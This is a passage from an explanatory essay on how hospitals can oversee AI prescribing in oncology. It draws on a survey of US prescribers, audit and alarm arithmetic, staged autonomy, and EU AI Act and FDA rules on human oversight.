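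Judging a case before seeing the AI's recommendation, as the tumour board in Mainz did, protects the clinician from automation bias, but it takes longer than checking a finished recommendation. When Bao and colleagues asked three intensive care doctors to predict which patients would die, the doctors took a median of 3.4 minutes to make a prediction and another 1.2 minutes to review the agent's.

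Agreement between a clinician and an AI can also be falsely reassuring. Rosenbacke and others, cited by Omeljančiuk and colleagues, found that clinicians tend to accept an AI's confirmation of their first opinion uncritically. They estimated that this produces errors in 5% to 30% of decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the AI are. In the intensive care test, the agent wrongly predicted 90-day survival for 33 patients, and at least two of the three doctors were also wrong about 20 of them.

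If the AI checks the clinician instead, she makes every decision and the software raises an alarm only when it finds a problem. The main difficulty is false alarms. Suppose she makes 80 decisions a day, four of them mistakes, and the software detects three of the four. If it also flags 5% of her 76 sound decisions, she gets about seven alarms a day, three of them justified. If it flags 20%, she gets about 18, and five out of six are false. She will soon learn to click past them. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) suggests that a more capable AI model could check the alarms before they reach a person. This might reduce false alarms, but the paper is a proposal from authors with ties to a health company and reports no results for patients.

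Reviewing decisions only on appeal costs the least, but it relies on the patient, who knows the least about the treatment, to notice a problem. A violin maker, for example, may not suspect one until his fingers go numb. Appeals are a useful addition, especially if nurses can make them too, but they can't be the main safeguard for treatment that can cause permanent harm.

An audit can find problems that no single reviewer would notice, such as an update that causes errors in patients over 70, but only if it covers enough cases. If the error rate doubled from 3% to 6%, auditors checking 50 cases would expect three errors instead of one or two, a difference that could easily be chance. In 500 cases they would expect 30 instead of 15, which should alarm them.

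A hospital can combine these designs by using fixed rules to block known dangers, sending uncertain and value-dependent cases to an oncologist, and having her check four randomly chosen cases a day from the rest. Without the random checks, nobody would know whether the error rate among the unseen cases was still 3%. Reviewing 32 referred cases and four random ones would take her about 7.2 hours a day, less than half the time that full review takes. That is still a full-time job, and a hospital that expects AI to save it an oncologist's salary may not want to pay for it.

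When the patient's values matter, the clinician should talk to him before looking at the AI's recommendation. Otherwise she may ask only the questions that the recommendation brings to mind.

### What 136 US prescribers wanted

LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 clinicians (102 physicians, 30 nurse practitioners and four physician assistants), 86% of whom already used AI at work. They found little support for AI prescribing without a clinician's sign-off, and also asked what clinicians would require before allowing it. Support varied with the drug and the patient.

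| Type of prescription | Support for patients without complex conditions | Support for medically complex patients |
|---|---|---|
| Refill of a low-risk drug | 23.5% | 14% |
| Refill of a high-risk drug | 5% or less | 5% or less |
| New prescription, low-risk drug | 5% or less | 5% or less |
| New prescription, high-risk drug | 5% or less | 5% or less |

More than 83% opposed AI prescribing without sign-off in every category except low-risk refills.

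The survey then described a system that stops and passes a case to a clinician when its calibrated confidence falls below a set level. About two-thirds of respondents (67.4%) said they would not permit AI to prescribe without this mechanism. That figure probably overstates how much the mechanism reassures people, because the survey had no separate option for clinicians who would never let AI prescribe, and this answer was the closest to their view.

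Respondents compared the safety of two systems with that of one that never passes cases on, using a scale on which 3 meant "about the same". They rated a system with calibrated confidence as safer, with an average of 3.71, and one with unreliable confidence as less safe, with an average of 2.06. The reason for the low rating may have been that clinicians would relax whenever the unreliable system did not pass a case on.

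No single party had majority support for setting the threshold at which the system must ask for help. Regulators, independent clinical boards and similar bodies together received 59.5%, while AI companies received 5.3%. Who sets it matters because the threshold determines both the oncologist's workload and how many errors go unnoticed. A company that sells its system as a way to save time has a reason to choose a threshold that makes the system ask less often.

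LaRocco and colleagues also separated two reasons for doubt. In one scenario, several drugs were defensible and the evidence didn't clearly favour any of them, and 71.0% of clinicians wanted to see the competing options with the system's confidence in each. In the other, the system had rarely seen similar patients, and 46.9% wanted only the patient's data and no recommendation, though 36.9% still wanted the options. The violin maker's case mainly fits the first scenario, so most of these clinicians would presumably want the screen to show capecitabine alone beside the combination.

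Finally, respondents considered four scenarios in which a patient had a serious reaction to a drug that AI had prescribed. For each, they rated from 0 to 5 how responsible the AI company, the regulator, the health system, the clinician and the patient were. On average, the three organisations got higher ratings than the two individuals in every scenario. The gap was smallest when the AI had reported low confidence and the clinician had reviewed the case and agreed with it. Patients always got the lowest rating, even though they had consented to the use of AI.

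LaRocco and colleagues conclude that clinicians will accept more responsibility if the system shows its level of confidence, but the evidence for this is thin. Their main comparison averages the ratings for clinicians and patients into one result for "individuals". The low ratings for patients pull that result down, so it can't show that respondents held clinicians less responsible than companies. Respondents did rate clinicians who had agreed with the AI as more responsible when its confidence was low than when it was high, but only by 0.16 points. Rating a clinician as responsible in an invented case is also different from agreeing to be sued, and one respondent wrote that if providers take on liability, "they should be compensated."

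The sample has other limits. Most respondents worked for a single university hospital system, and the researchers suspect that people with negative views were more likely to answer. The published breakdown has no category for oncology. Cancer doctors might be stricter, because their drugs are more dangerous, or more willing to delegate, because they already follow detailed protocols.

### Does safe autonomy turn back into supervision?

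LaRocco and colleagues argue that a safe autonomous prescriber must stop when it is uncertain, identify the type of uncertainty, and leave a record that people can check. They say such a system resembles a closely supervised adviser more than an autonomous agent. If so, the dispute over replacing clinicians is smaller than it seems, because an AI safe enough to prescribe autonomously would still usually work under human supervision.

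The claim is plausible for the system as a whole but not for each patient. In the workload example, a clinician reviews 12 cases and 68 orders take effect without her. For those 68 patients, the AI has replaced her, however well she reviews the other 12. They may get good treatment, perhaps better than if she had reviewed their cases in a hurry, but none of them has a clinician who knows the case.

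How accurate the claim is depends on how many cases the system refers to a clinician. For repeat prescriptions of a low-risk drug, it might refer one in twenty, and it would be autonomous in any ordinary sense. For a first course of chemotherapy, many patients have more than one reasonable option and the drugs can do lasting damage, so a careful system would refer most cases. The oncologist would then make nearly all the decisions herself, with the AI's help.

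LaRocco and colleagues consider the objection that they ask too much. Doctors prescribe drugs that nobody fully understands, and regulators of driverless cars rely on restricted use and investigations after accidents, without requiring an explanation of every turn. A hospital could likewise restrict AI to a few simple decisions and audit the results. They reply that each case still needs some signal of doubt, because without one the system has no way to determine when to stop. This reply is convincing for broad authority to prescribe, but less so for a narrow task, such as postponing a cycle of chemotherapy when the platelet count is below a fixed number, where the rule itself determines when to stop.

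Zabolotnii and colleagues propose increasing a system's autonomy in stages, based on its performance. It would first monitor and raise alarms, then make recommendations that people review, and only then act directly on a few well-defined tasks, still under supervision. A hospital could apply this to the violin maker's later cycles by requiring a clinician to approve each postponement until a few hundred had gone well, then letting the system postpone cycles unless a clinician vetoes it. The hospital should also be ready to move back a stage, particularly after an update, because the earlier results came from a different version of the system.

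### What the law requires of oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, remain aware of the danger of relying on it too much, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and interrupt the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, in this case the hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

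The Act covers information, competence and the authority to refuse. It sets no minimum time per case, although Article 26 also calls for "necessary support", which a court might take to include time. It also doesn't forbid hospitals from penalising refusals. Omeljančiuk and colleagues point out that software can let a doctor override it while her workplace penalises her for doing so. They add that knowing about automation bias doesn't protect anyone from it.

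Article 14 does not clearly require a clinician to approve each treatment. It requires oversight to match the system's risks and autonomy, so a developer might argue that a veto or selective review is enough. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether that is acceptable for chemotherapy.

These duties do not yet apply to hospitals. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that already need a safety assessment under EU law, including most medical software that recommends treatment.

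In the United States, the 2016 exemption from device regulation covers decision-support software only if clinicians can review its recommendations independently, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, explains what they need for this review. The agency expects a plain-language account of the software's intended patients, the information it needs, how it reaches its recommendations and what evidence supports them. The software should also flag missing or unusual patient data. Software for urgent decisions generally doesn't qualify for the exemption, because clinicians have no time to review the recommendations independently.

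The 2026 version is more lenient towards software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. The violin maker has more than one appropriate option, so this leniency would probably not extend to a system that showed his oncologist only the combination. LaRocco and colleagues note that the agency regulates agents that prescribe by themselves, but complain that its 2025 draft guidance on AI devices relies on average accuracy measured before release. An oncologist also needs to know the system's confidence in its recommendation for the individual patient.

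The agency regulates devices, not the practice of medicine, so it can require software to be open to independent review, but it can't make a hospital give the oncologist 12 minutes to do that review.
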